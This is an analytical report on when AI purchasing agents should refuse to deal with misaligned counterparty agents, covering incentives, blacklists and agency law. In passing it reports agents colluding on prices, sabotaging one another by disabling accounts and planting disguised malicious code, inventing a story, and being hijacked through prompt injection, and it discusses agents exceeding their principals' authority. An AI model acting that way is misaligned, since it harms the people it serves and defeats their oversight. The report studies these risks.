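# When AI agents should refuse to deal with misaligned AI agents

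## What it means for one AI agent to refuse another

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, on someone's behalf. Agents now deal with other agents as well as with people, and some of those agents lie, cheat or break rules. An agent that meets one of them can walk away from the deal, or go further and put the offender on a shared blacklist or join others in refusing to trade with it. People have long treated each other this way. Athenians ostracised citizens, religious communities shun members, and governments bar dishonest contractors from public work. The question of when an AI agent that serves its user well should do the same is newer and unsettled.

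Here, "refusal" means that one AI agent declines to make a deal with another. AI developers mostly use the word for a model that turns down a request from its own user.

AI agents have recently begun to trade with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company let its model, Claude, buy and sell their belongings for a week. The agents made 186 deals with each other, worth just over $4,000 in total, without anyone approving individual deals. Outside such experiments, *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of payments through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services by itself. On one blockchain, the running total was roughly 1,500 in mid-2025 and had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. Many presumably went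 to ordinary online services that don't use a selling agent, so the count is at best an upper limit on agent-to-agent trade through that channel. Small firms are starting to give agents larger sums. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a snack maker gives her agent $400 to build an advertising campaign with images, music and a script. In June, Mastercard (2026) launched a payment service for agents that buy from and sell to each other at high speed.

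### A bakery and a flagged supplier

Suppose a bakery lets an agent buy its flour. The best offer comes from a supplier that also sells through an agent, and a detector has flagged the supplier's agent for a forged food-safety certificate. A flag is a report or detector result saying that an agent has broken a rule; it may be wrong. The figures are invented:

- An honest deal is worth $200 to the bakery. A dishonest one costs it $1,000. The next-best supplier is worth $150.
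- The supplier earns $50 a month from honest trade with the bakery and $800 from cheating it once, as much as sixteen months of honest trade would bring.
- In this market 2% of agents cheat. The detector flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest agents.

The bakery is its agent's principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. The supplier's agent is the counterparty, the agent on the other side of a possible deal. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes the same distinction. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the business that deploys the model and the user. An AI agent negotiating for someone else is a "non-principal agent", and Claude should be courteous to it as long as it is courteous in return, but need not obey it. If the supplier's agent writes "skip the certificate check", the bakery's agent should treat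 the message as information about the supplier rather than as an order.

*SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes four levels of autonomy that an agent like the bakery's might have. An advisory agent only recommends. A supervised agent carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction and passes exceptions to a human. A delegated agent handles a broad range of transactions within set policies, with periodic human review. A fully autonomous agent has only high-level goals and constraints. A supervised agent would refer the flagged supplier to the baker and wait. Agents at the delegated level and above have to decide for themselves whether to deal with the supplier, so the bakery's agent in this example is a delegated one.

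### Four things "misaligned" can mean

In this report, a misaligned agent is one that pursues aims or uses means that its principal, the law or the rules of the setting do not allow. The definition is deliberately broad because the same forged certificate could have come about in at least four different ways.

The supplier's agent may have defied its own principal. The owner wants honest sales, but the agent forges certificates to close deals. AI safety researchers usually have this case in mind when they call an agent misaligned. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports something close to this in a pricing game. Between three and eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, could talk in a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. An agent that did this for a shopkeeper who wanted profit within the law would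 be defying her.

Or the agent may have supplied the forgery because its dishonest owner ordered it to. In that case nothing has gone wrong between the agent and its owner, and replacing the agent would not help the bakery, because the owner can give the next agent the same order.

An outsider may have hijacked the agent by planting instructions in a web page or message that it read, in which case the supplier is a victim too. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Anthropic names it as a risk for markets like the one it ran, and Mao and colleagues also list malicious add-ons that drain an agent's wallet.

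Finally, the agent may have made a mistake, such as attaching the wrong file or filling an empty field with a certificate number that does not exist. In *Project Deal*, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Another made up a story about moving house while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog. Neither action benefited anyone, which is some evidence that both were mistakes.

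Hard bargaining alone does not justify refusing to deal with an agent. In one market, a stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a weaker one got $38 for it from the same buyer. The buyer did worse against the stronger agent, but that agent broke no rule. A bakery that refused every agent able to out-negotiate its own would be protecting itself from competition.

### What the bakery's agent can see

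The bakery's agent has the supplier's conduct, its credentials and what others report about it. It cannot inspect the supplier's aims. Each of the four histories tends to leave somewhat different traces:

| What happened | Conduct | Credentials | Reports by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent defied its principal | Forgeries recur until someone alerts the owner | The owner's identity checks out | Complaints about this agent, few about the owner's other dealings |
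| The agent obeyed a dishonest principal | Forgeries continue after a warning, or under a new agent | Identity may be genuine or recently changed | Complaints follow the owner |
| An outsider hijacked the agent | A sudden break with past behaviour | Genuine, but in the wrong hands | A clean record, then a cluster of complaints |
| The agent made a mistake | An isolated error that benefits nobody | A valid certificate exists and the supplier can produce it | Mostly clean |

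These are tendencies, and a dishonest owner can imitate the bottom row by apologising and sending a better forgery.

An agent's conduct can be a misleading guide to its aims, as one experiment in Anthropic's multiagent study shows. Three copies of the same model worked on one piece of software, each with instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Each was following its instructions, yet in every model tested the agents soon treated the others as deliberate saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Some runs ended in a truce once the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted. This happened in 98% of 120 runs with Mythos 5, a recent model, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never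 settled. The agents were therefore wrong at first to infer hostile aims from hostile-looking conduct, but their retaliation then produced real misconduct. An observer could also have blamed the wrong agent for the disguised code.

Agents do better when they can check one source against another. In a second test, Anthropic had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, but didn't warn it that one scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lying rate rose, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The bakery's agent has only one certificate and would need to get other reports to check it against, for instance by asking the laboratory named on it.

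For now, an agent can learn little about another agent from credentials or reports from others. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, would add identity checks and a portable reputation, but Mao and colleagues describe it as a draft with limited deployment in early 2026. Even a verified identity would show only whose agent it is, not why it sent a forged certificate. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) points out that researchers on multi-agent systems have worked on norms, trust and reputation for decades, and lists all three as missing from current AI agents. Anthropic's researchers write that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". In the Chainalysis figures, the median new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit. An older agent may be using a new wallet, but a seller who looks up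 the wallet's history will often find none. Where reports do exist, a competitor may have planted them.

*Claude's Constitution* permits Claude to treat another agent with suspicion if it becomes clear that the agent is being adversarial or behaving with ill intent. Adversarial behaviour can show up in a transcript, but the bakery's agent has to guess at ill intent.

### From dealing as usual to refusing third parties

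Suspicion still leaves the bakery's agent with a good many choices. From mildest to most severe, it can:

1. Deal as usual, and ignore the flag.
2. Ask for proof, such as confirmation from the laboratory that issued the certificate.
3. Deal on protected terms. A third party holds the bakery's money until an inspector passes the flour (escrow), or the supplier posts a bond, money it deposits in advance and forfeits if it cheats.
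4. Decline this one deal and buy from the next-best supplier.
5. Refuse all deals with the supplier, for a period or for good.
6. Report the forgery to the supplier's owner, the trading platform or a food-safety authority.
7. Blacklist the supplier, by entering it on a shared list of agents that the list's users refuse to deal with.
8. Join a boycott, in which many buyers refuse the same target.
9. Refuse those who still deal with the target, for instance by dropping a delivery firm that keeps the supplier as a customer. This is secondary refusal.

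This order is rough, because an owner who doesn't know about the forgery may be grateful for a report, and the bakery can report the supplier and still buy from it. The larger change comes when other buyers act on the bakery's word. If only the bakery stops buying, the supplier loses $50 a month in sales. If a hundred similar buyers share a blacklist, it loses $5,000 a month, possibly because of one flag that ninety-nine of them never examined.

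Software exists for the milder responses. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which two agents sign an agreement and escrow holds the payment and the goods. A separate "evaluator" agent judges whether the delivery meets the terms, and the system then releases or returns the money. The evaluator is a target because whoever compromises it controls the verdict. The developers behind a related standard cite more than $3 million in agent-to-agent transactions with no escrow or verification, though that figure is unaudited.

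The best-developed model of severe refusal is a government's exclusion of firms, which applies to AI agents only by analogy. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4*, a US agency that excludes a contractor must enter it in a shared database within three working days, and other agencies may not award it new contracts without a compelling reason. Government contractors also may not give an excluded firm a subcontract above $45,000, except for off-the-shelf goods or when there is a compelling reason. Officials can extend an exclusion to affiliates after giving them notice, and a new company with the same managers or owners as the excluded one can count as an affiliate. This last provision is aimed at whitewashing, which means shedding a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. Whitewashing would be easier for AI agents, since copying an agent takes much less effort than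 founding a company.

### Protective and punitive refusal

Two agents can decline the same deal for different reasons, and much of the dispute is about which reasons are good ones. A refusal is protective if the agent declines because the deal would harm its principal or make the agent or its principal party to a wrong. It is punitive if the deal would be safe and profitable but the agent declines in order to penalise the counterparty.

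If *p* is the chance that the supplier cheats, the deal is worth an average of 200(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 200 − 1,200*p*, dollars to the bakery. The next-best supplier is worth $150, so the flagged supplier is the better choice only if *p* is below 50/1,200, or about 4%. For an agent picked at random, with a 2% chance of cheating, the deal is worth $176 and the bakery should buy. A flag from this detector raises *p* well above 4%, so refusing to deal on ordinary terms is then protective.

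Now suppose the supplier offers to pay an independent laboratory to test the flour before escrow releases any money. The laboratory finds the flour sound and issues a genuine certificate. The bakery no longer risks losing $1,000, no customer eats uncertified bread, and the deal is worth the full $200. If the bakery's agent still refuses because of the earlier forgery, the refusal is punitive and costs the bakery $50. This suggests a practical test for mixed motives, which is whether the agent still refuses once the deal has been made safe and lawful.

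Refusing to deal with another agent to avoid complicity is protective even when the deal would be profitable. If a supplier offered a bakery stolen flour of good quality, the bakery might profit from buying it, but it would be handling stolen goods.

Protective and punitive refusals have the same immediate effect on the supplier, which loses $50 a month either way, but they should end for different reasons. A protective refusal should end when the danger does, whereas a punitive one lasts until the penalty is sufficient, so somebody has to decide how much is sufficient and who has the standing to impose it. Under US procurement law, agencies may exclude a contractor only "for the Government's protection and not for purposes of punishment", so the Federal Acquisition Regulation directs officials to consider whether the firm reported its own wrongdoing, repaid what it owed and repaired its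 controls. Officials also consider how much harm the firm did and whether its managers accept how serious it was. These facts help to predict the next offence, but a judge would also consider them in setting a sentence, which makes protection and punishment hard to separate in practice.

There are three positions, depending on how much weight one gives each purpose. The first is that agents should refuse known rule-breakers even when a particular deal would be safe and profitable, because cheating becomes unprofitable once enough partners refuse. The second is that an agent should refuse only to protect its principal or to avoid taking part in wrongdoing, and should leave penalties to courts, regulators and platforms. The third is that an agent should usually keep trading, but on terms, such as proof, escrow or a bond, that leave the counterparty little to gain from cheating.

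## The case for refusing in order to enforce rules

If the bakery's agent turns down tested, certified flour because of an earlier forgery, the bakery loses $50 and gets nothing in return. The best argument for accepting that loss is that markets already depend on people who accept such losses. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University applies this argument to AI agents, saying they should help punish rule-breakers, for example by "refusing to do business with an entity that flouts the law".

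### If agents don't shun anyone

The argument begins with how law works today. Many legal rules are enforced by private parties, if they are enforced at all. A firm that breaks its contracts gets a bad reputation, and other firms stop dealing with it. Even state enforcement depends on individuals choosing to cooperate, since police officers have to be willing to make arrests and judges have to be willing to issue rulings.

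AI agents are starting to make the business decisions that enforce rules in this way. One example in the paper is a test that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, proposed in 2023, in which an AI is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. To pass, the agent would have to find a manufacturer, sign supply contracts, and arrange warehousing and insurance, so it would repeatedly choose business partners. A human manager might drop a supplier who ignores court orders, but an agent with instructions only about price, quality and delivery times has no reason to.

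Once enough of a supplier's customers are agents that will buy from anyone, the supplier loses little business by ignoring a court order, and its human owners have one less reason to obey. An agent could therefore follow every law itself and still weaken its enforcement by buying from suppliers that break it.

This last step is a prediction. The paper doesn't estimate how much compliance depends on shunning rather than on fines, lawsuits or conscience, and human managers also overlook a lot for a good price. But the argument holds even if these managers are fairly lax, as long as the agents that replace them are laxer.

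### Who decides what counts as cheating

Shunning deters a seller only if enough buyers shun the same conduct. The theory behind the Knight paper comes from Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who now works on AI, and the political scientist Barry Weingast. *What is Law?* (2011) describes one seller and two buyers who trade every period, with no court or police force. The buyers pay in advance, and the seller sometimes has a chance to save money by delivering something worse than it promised. A buyer can punish the seller only by skipping the next purchase.

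One buyer's refusal to deal with a seller who cheats may not be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a seller has two buyers who each pay $100 a month, proper delivery costs the seller $60 per buyer, and the seller values a dollar next month at 95 cents today. Cheating one buyer saves the seller $60. If only that buyer stays away the next month, the seller loses $40 in profit, worth $38 today, so cheating pays. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses $80, worth $76 today, and would have done better to deliver.

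But the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. A delivery two days late can ruin a buyer who keeps no stock but make no difference to one with a full warehouse. In the model, each buyer's standard is private, so the seller can't follow it and the second buyer can't tell whether the first has a real grievance. The solution is a body that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) calls this a classification institution. Such an institution doesn't need the power to punish anyone, and the paper's examples range from village elders to the US Supreme Court.

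A buyer will join a boycott only if the shared rules protect it often enough. Suppose the goods are worth $200 to a buyer, and a seller with nothing to fear cheats it one month in ten. The buyer then makes $80 a month on average (0.9 × 200 − 100), which it gives up by staying away for a month. Complete deterrence would bring it another $20 a month from then on, worth $380 today. If the other buyer joins too, staying away is worthwhile as long as the shared rules cover at least 80/380, or 21%, of the conduct this buyer objects to, so a buyer can gain from enforcing rules that are quite far from its own views.

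The buyers in the model don't care about each other, but each has a reason to boycott a seller for a month for cheating the other, because doing so protects it from being cheated too. If a buyer keeps trading with the seller, it reveals that it no longer finds the rules worth enforcing. The seller and the other buyer both notice, nobody expects another joint boycott, and the seller goes back to cheating both buyers.

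This incentive is strong because each of the two buyers is indispensable. In a market with thousands of buyers, one that quietly keeps trading hardly changes what anybody expects. The model shows that such an order can hold together, but it does not explain how buyers would settle on one institution.

Hadfield and Weingast derive the features the institution needs from the same reasoning. Its classifications have to be public and clear, with one recognised authority to settle doubtful cases, because a buyer who boycotts alone loses money for nothing. They have to be stable, because buyers join a boycott now in order to be protected later under the same rules. They have to be general, because nobody can list in advance every way a delivery might go wrong, and buyers must be able to predict how the institution would treat a new case. The people who run it have to be neutral, or their rulings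 will depend on bribes and friendships that outsiders can't foresee. Buyers also need a chance to present evidence and arguments. Legal philosophers have drawn up similar lists of what makes a system lawful, often on moral grounds, whereas this list follows from what it takes to keep a boycott going.

A less attractive implication is that the rules have to protect only the buyers whose cooperation the boycott needs. If two members of an elite can together deter the seller, the rules may leave a peasant who also buys from it unprotected. A blacklist that relied on a few large platforms could likewise leave small firms unprotected.

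Such an order is sometimes impossible because the parties' views are too far apart, the institution is too erratic, the transactions are too complex to classify reliably, or people doubt that others have switched to the new rules. The last condition fits today's agent markets, which have no generally accepted registry or rulebook.

### Accusations and findings

The Knight First Amendment Institute paper applies these ideas to an agent that picks suppliers for a large retailer. The retailer has told it to consider price, quality and reliability, and may have thousands of suppliers, so nobody can check every choice. One scenario concerns whether a long-standing supplier has paid its taxes. Many people may have accused it on social media, a lower court may have found it guilty, or it may only have expressed political support for not paying.

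The paper leaves the answer to the community concerned, but the theory separates these cases fairly well. A court finding comes from a neutral body that has heard the supplier's side, and every other buyer can look it up, so buyers can coordinate on it even if an appeal might later overturn it. Different buyers will believe different posts on social media, so they can't coordinate on an accusation made there. Political support for not paying taxes breaks no rule, and the paper argues against agents putting pressure on partners over party politics.

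By this standard, the detector's flag on the bakery's supplier is closer to an accusation than a finding. It is enough to justify a protective refusal, which only has to reduce the bakery's own risk. A punitive refusal should require something like a ruling from a food-safety authority.

Other scenarios raise different problems. In one, a local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who allegedly opposed the official's re-election, so dropping the supplier would be a political favour rather than enforcement. In another, a prospective supplier's salesperson disparages a racial group in emails. One community might want agents to reject the supplier, while another might consider the salesperson's opinions irrelevant to the deal. A single worldwide blacklist would impose one community's answer on both. In a third, the retailer is the offender. A supplier has won a small-claims judgment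 against it and wants to be paid before delivering again. An agent that refuses to deal with firms that defy courts should also tell its own principal to pay.

The paper proposes Model Specification Institutions to give agents rulings as fast as they trade. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write the standards, and agents could query a service based on them in the middle of a deal. A retailers' trade association might run one that commits its members' agents to resisting political pressure, and a state might run one that confirms whether a court order exists. Retailers could choose whether to join the association's scheme, and those that joined would have agreed to the expense of punitive refusal. That would meet the obvious objection that the agent is spending its principal's money on a public cause.

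### How many partners have to refuse

Suppose everyone agrees on what to punish. Whether refusal then deters a supplier depends on five quantities:

- *g* is what the supplier gains by cheating once, on top of an honest month's profit.
- *v* is its profit from a month of honest trade.
- *δ* is the value to it today of a dollar due next month. This is lower if the supplier is impatient or may soon shut down.
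- *d* is the chance that someone detects the cheating.
- *m* is the share of its possible partners who then refuse to deal with it.

Cheating brings in *g* at once. If someone detects it, the supplier loses *m·v* in every later month. Those losses are worth *m·v*(*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) today, which adds up to *m·v·δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying by the chance of detection gives the condition under which refusal deters the cheat:

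*g* ≤ *δ·d·m·v* / (1 − *δ*)

Now let the supplier in the bakery example sell to a different buyer each month, drawn from a large pool. An honest sale still earns it $50 and a cheat an extra $800. With *δ* at 0.95, losing $50 a month for good is worth $950 today, and a 90% chance of detection brings the expected loss down to $855. At least 800/855 of the buyers, or about 94%, must therefore refuse. Small changes in the assumptions move this figure a long way:

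| Change from the example | Share of buyers who must refuse |
|---|---|
| No change | 94% |
| Cheating gains $400 instead of $800 | 47% |
| The supplier is more patient (*δ* = 0.99) | 18% |
| The supplier is less patient (*δ* = 0.90) | Even 100% is too few |
| Detection rate of 80% | Even 100% is too few |

These figures assume that refusal lasts forever. The expected loss falls to $393 if every buyer refuses for a year and then forgives, and to $43 if the supplier can return after a month under a new name. Hadfield told Patel (2025), in *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*, that agents should at a minimum have to register, much as companies do. She considers agents that can duplicate themselves an unsolved problem.

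Waiting for an official finding makes punishment fairer, but it also weakens deterrence, and a long enough delay can mean that punishment deters no one. If the authority needs an extra year to confirm the forgery and buyers keep trading in the meantime, the expected loss from universal refusal drops from $855 to about $462.

Some suppliers, however, have much more to lose. Suppose a supplier has a hundred regular customers, each worth $50 a month. If it cheats one of them and only that customer leaves for good, its expected loss is already $855, so no blacklist is needed. Joint refusal matters most when partners rarely meet twice, or when a supplier can cheat many customers before any of them finds out. If this supplier could cheat all hundred in the same month, the 94% requirement would apply again.

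The calculation leaves out honest suppliers that buyers refuse by mistake. Such mistakes weaken deterrence, because a supplier gains less by staying honest if it may be blacklisted anyway.

Getting 94% of human buyers to join a boycott would be very hard. It might be easier with AI agents, because one developer's decision can shape how every copy of a model behaves. But the bakery could still tell its own agent to keep buying, and it would have good reason to.

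### Why a buyer would rather keep trading

Each buyer does best if the others refuse to deal with the supplier and it keeps buying. In a pool of a thousand buyers, the bakery's readiness to refuse adds about 86 cents to the expected cost of cheating, yet the bakery gives up $50 whenever it turns the supplier away. Refusing also won't undo the forgery. A supplier that is short of customers may cut its prices, which makes buying from it more tempting. If every buyer reasons this way, nobody follows the blacklist.

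Economists have studied this problem among human traders for decades. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori showed that cooperation can survive even among people who seldom meet the same partner again. One method works even if people know only what has happened to them personally. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating everyone else, so cheating spreads through the community, and fear of that collapse keeps people honest. AI agents shouldn't copy this method, since a single malfunction might set off the collapse.

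Kandori's other method gives each member a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community updates systematically. With such labels, a community can achieve any outcome that benefits all its members. A label can record both whether a member cheated and whether it refused to deal with a cheat when it should have, so a buyer who breaks the boycott also loses standing. For AI agents this would amount to secondary refusal, in which other firms would stop dealing with the bakery because it bought the supplier's flour.

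Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, made a related argument about the private judges who settled disputes between medieval merchants. Reputation can keep traders honest, but in a large community nobody can know everyone's past. In their model, a judge keeps the records. A trader can pay to ask about a partner before dealing, and only a trader who has asked may later complain to the judge, so each has a selfish reason to check. Traders then avoid anyone who has failed to pay a judgment. Milgrom and colleagues conclude that the system got merchants to punish violators and give evidence against them, even though doing either might leave them worse off.

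Hadfield and Weingast find this kind of solution unsatisfying. It relies on buyers punishing anyone who fails to punish a cheater, then anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. They find it hard to see why anyone would have an independent reason to follow such a chain, and point out that most such models assume everyone agrees on what cheating is.

The economic historian Avner Greif suggested a more self-interested motive. He studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean who relied on human agents overseas. On his account, they all refused to hire an agent who had cheated any one of them. Refusing was in each merchant's own interest, because an agent whom most merchants refuse has little future business to lose, so he is more likely to cheat whoever hires him or must be paid more to stay honest.

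The same could happen with AI agents. Once most buyers have dropped the flour supplier, it has less to lose by cheating the bakery. The bakery may have first refused to buy from the supplier to punish it, but now it also has to protect itself. It would not need to refuse for that reason if the flour were independently tested before payment.

Historians dispute both medieval examples. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, re-examined the French fairs that Milgrom and his co-authors had used as their setting, and found that public institutions enforced the contracts there. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) reject the wider view that private arrangements successfully stood in for public ones, including among the Maghribi traders. Greif has defended his account. If the critics are right, nobody should expect blacklists to replace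 courts. This criticism does less damage to the Knight paper's case, because the paper proposes private refusal as a support for public law, with courts and legislatures still deciding much of what is wrongful.

### A boycott among learning agents

In *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019) tried to build a boycott into AI agents. The agents were small programs that learn by trial and error to collect rewards, much simpler than the language models behind today's shopping agents. In the first test, five of them gathered apples on a grid. To protect the trees, a rule limited each agent to three apples at a time. Four agents complied, while a "defective" one took up to five.

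The method has two parts. A detector examines what each agent has taken and flags those that broke the rule. Here a simple count was enough, and the detector made no errors. The compliant agents then learn from an altered reward:

altered reward = own reward − *B* × average reward of the flagged agents

*B*, the boycotting ratio, sets how much of its own harvest an agent will sacrifice to reduce an offender's. At zero, only its own harvest counts. The agents collected these numbers of apples, on average:

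| Boycotting ratio *B* | The defective agent | Each compliant agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,063.3 | 976.0 |
| 0.5 | 1,013.9 | 963.8 |
| 1 | 891.7 | 949.5 |
| 1.5 | 871.7 | 948.6 |
| 2 | 818.0 | 909.9 |

When all five agents complied, each collected 984.7 apples, so an agent still gained by breaking the rule at a ratio of 0.5 but not at 1. The boycott also reduced the compliant agents' totals. At a ratio of 1, the four of them together lost 106 apples, while the offender lost 172. At a ratio of 2, they lost more than the offender did, 264 apples compared with 245.

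A stronger offender was harder to deter. In a second test, the offender could gather apples twice as fast as the others, and the rule required a form of restraint that a simple count couldn't detect. A trained neural network identified offenders with high accuracy, and its accuracy improved the longer it observed them. Breaking the rule stopped benefiting the offender only at a ratio of 1.5.

The third test returned to the three-apple rule with ten agents. Sun and colleagues fixed eight as compliant, set the ratio at 2, and compared what the other two would earn by complying or defecting. The table gives the average harvest of one of those two:

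| | The other complies | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Complies, no boycott | 728.1 | 677.4 |
| Defects, no boycott | 935.0 | 844.2 |
| Complies, with boycott | 728.1 | 683.1 |
| Defects, with boycott | 481.0 | 677.8 |

Without the boycott, each agent did better by defecting, whether the other complied or defected. The boycott made complying the better choice in both cases, so mutual compliance became a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could gain by changing only its own choice.

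If the other agent defected, however, complying yielded only slightly more than defecting: 683.1 apples against 677.8. An offender's harvest rose from 481.0 to 677.8 when there was a second offender, presumably because the eight compliant agents had to divide their pressure between two targets. With a third offender, defecting might again have yielded more than complying. This matters because Sun and colleagues assumed throughout that at least 80% of agents comply from the start, and left open how far that share could fall and how detector errors would affect the boycott.

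The word "boycott" also has an unusual meaning here. The compliant agents boycotted the offender by going after apples it was likely to want. They had no deals with it to refuse. In the flour market, the nearest equivalent would be for the bakery to buy up the supplier's grain, which goes well beyond refusing to buy its flour.

Sun and colleagues expect that too high a ratio could drive compliant agents away, much as high taxes lead more people to evade them. This couldn't happen in their tests, because the eight agents had to boycott at whatever ratio the researchers chose. None could leave the punishing to others, as the bakery is tempted to do.

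## The case for refusing only to protect the user or avoid complicity

There is a good case that it is proper for the bakery to want to leave punishment to others, although this is a problem if agents are supposed to enforce rules. The bakery uses its agent to buy flour, and nobody appointed that agent to judge suppliers. On this view, an agent should make only protective refusals and leave courts, regulators and trading platforms to deal with whatever the supplier did to other people.

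### Whose money the agent spends

The legal form of this argument comes from agency law, which governs people (agents) who act for others (principals). Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare its rules with how AI agents work. A human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty and must do everything in that role for the principal's benefit. If you send someone to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and they find them for $9,000, they may not bill you for $10,000 and keep the difference, even if you never told them not to. The duty exists because no principal can list in advance everything an agent shouldn't do.

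When the bakery's agent turns down tested flour as punishment, it spends $50 of the bakery's money to act on its own judgement of a stranger. This isn't embezzlement, since the agent keeps none of the money. But if it does this every month for a year, the bakery loses $600, while all buyers share any gain from a more honest market.

Riedl and Desai also describe a form of disloyalty peculiar to AI agents. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, but buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has an arrangement with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. Letting agents refuse deals as punishment would make this favouritism harder to spot, because an agent could always cite some old complaint against the cheaper seller. If agents refuse only for reasons connected with the deal, the user can at least check whether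 the rejected item was unsafe or stolen.

Agency law was written for people and applies to software only by analogy, but one difference between people and AI agents strengthens the case for restraint. A human agent who has permission to spend $100 on a delivery and spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. An AI agent has no money of its own and isn't deterred by penalties, so if the bakery's agent exceeded its authority, the bakery would bear the cost unless it could recover the money from the developer.

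### When a principal can authorise punishment

The objection from loyalty doesn't apply if the bakery's owner tells her agent that she wants to punish forgers. People often pay extra to act on their principles, and an agent that carries out such an instruction is being loyal.

It is less clear what an agent may infer without an instruction. Agency law recognises implied authority, which covers whatever the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. and allows up to $100. The agent picks a $95 courier over the $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable lately. That is probably within its authority, since the extra $20 makes the delivery more likely to arrive on time, as the principal asked. By the same reasoning, if the bakery's agent is told to buy good flour at a good price, it may give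 up $50 to avoid a risky supplier, but not to avoid flour that a laboratory has already passed. If the bakery advertises that it buys only from suppliers with clean records, the agent has some reason to think the owner would approve of giving up the $50 even then, and should ask her.

An agent that makes thousands of small purchases can't keep asking, so it would need standing permission. This could take the form of the "scope of autonomy" described in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The user and the agent agree on this scope in advance, and it can record a maximum cost, the permitted tools and a time limit. The bakery's owner might tell her agent to punish forgery by refusing, for up to a year, any supplier that a food-safety authority has found guilty of it, as long as this costs no more than $50 a month.

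Some principals have less freedom to give such permission. A bakery owner can spend her own profits as she likes, but a pension fund manager is spending other people's money and owes them a similar duty.

This matters a lot for the enforcement case. A developer that made every copy of its model join a boycott without asking would be spending its users' money on its own cause. If users have to opt in, many will have the same reason as the bakery not to. Making refusal the default and letting users turn it off would keep more of them in the boycott, but it is debatable whether someone who never looked at the setting has authorised anything.

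### How likely cheating has to be

A protective refusal needs no special permission, because it is for the bakery's benefit. The agent does need to know how much risk justifies one. With probability *p* that the supplier cheats, the deal is worth 200 − 1,200*p* dollars to the bakery. If the next-best option is worth *A* dollars, the agent should decline when

*p* > (200 − *A*) / 1,200

| Value of the next-best option | Decline if the chance of cheating is above |
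|---|---|
| Nothing (no other supplier) | 16.7% |
| $100 | 8.3% |
| $150 (the bakery's case) | 4.2% |
| $180 | 1.7% |

The value of the next-best option should already allow for the chance that the other supplier cheats too.

Whether to refuse therefore depends on the bakery's alternatives as well as on the supplier. If a supplier has a 10% chance of cheating, the bakery should refuse it when the $150 alternative is available and buy from it when there is no alternative. With an alternative worth $180, the threshold is lower than the 2% chance that a randomly chosen agent cheats, so the bakery would go elsewhere even without a flag. A flag from the bakery's detector raises *p* above every threshold in the table, so on ordinary terms the agent should refuse a flagged supplier even if the bakery has no alternative.

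This calculation includes only the bakery's own $1,000 loss. Suppose bad flour would also make customers ill, at a cost to them of $4,000. If the agent counts their losses too, the deal is worth 200 − 5,200*p*, and the threshold falls from 4.2% to just under 1%. Most owners would presumably want their agents to count those losses, even if customers could never trace the illness to the bakery.

Under this approach, the supplier's past matters only as evidence about the next delivery. If the supplier evades taxes but this doesn't affect its flour, the risk of a bad delivery (*p*) doesn't change and the agent buys. If the supplier has stopped paying its mill, the next delivery may be late or adulterated, so *p* rises. The agent could therefore keep buying from a serious tax evader while dropping a firm whose only fault is storing flour in a damp warehouse. Anyone who wants agents to support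 the law will find that perverse. Defenders of the approach can reply that a purchasing agent can reasonably estimate whether flour will arrive in good condition, but has no particular competence to judge how severely to punish a tax offence.

### Deals that are wrong in themselves

An agent that weighs only profit and loss may also commit crimes. Suppose buying stolen flour would save the bakery $100, with a 1% chance of a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is $50, so an agent that cared only about the bakery's money would buy it. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, calls such agents "AI henchmen". A henchman obeys the law when breaking it would be bad for its principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. The article argues for agents that are loyal only within the law and refuse illegal acts, even profitable ones. The bakery's owner can authorise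 a costly refusal, but under this proposal she couldn't get her agent to buy stolen flour.

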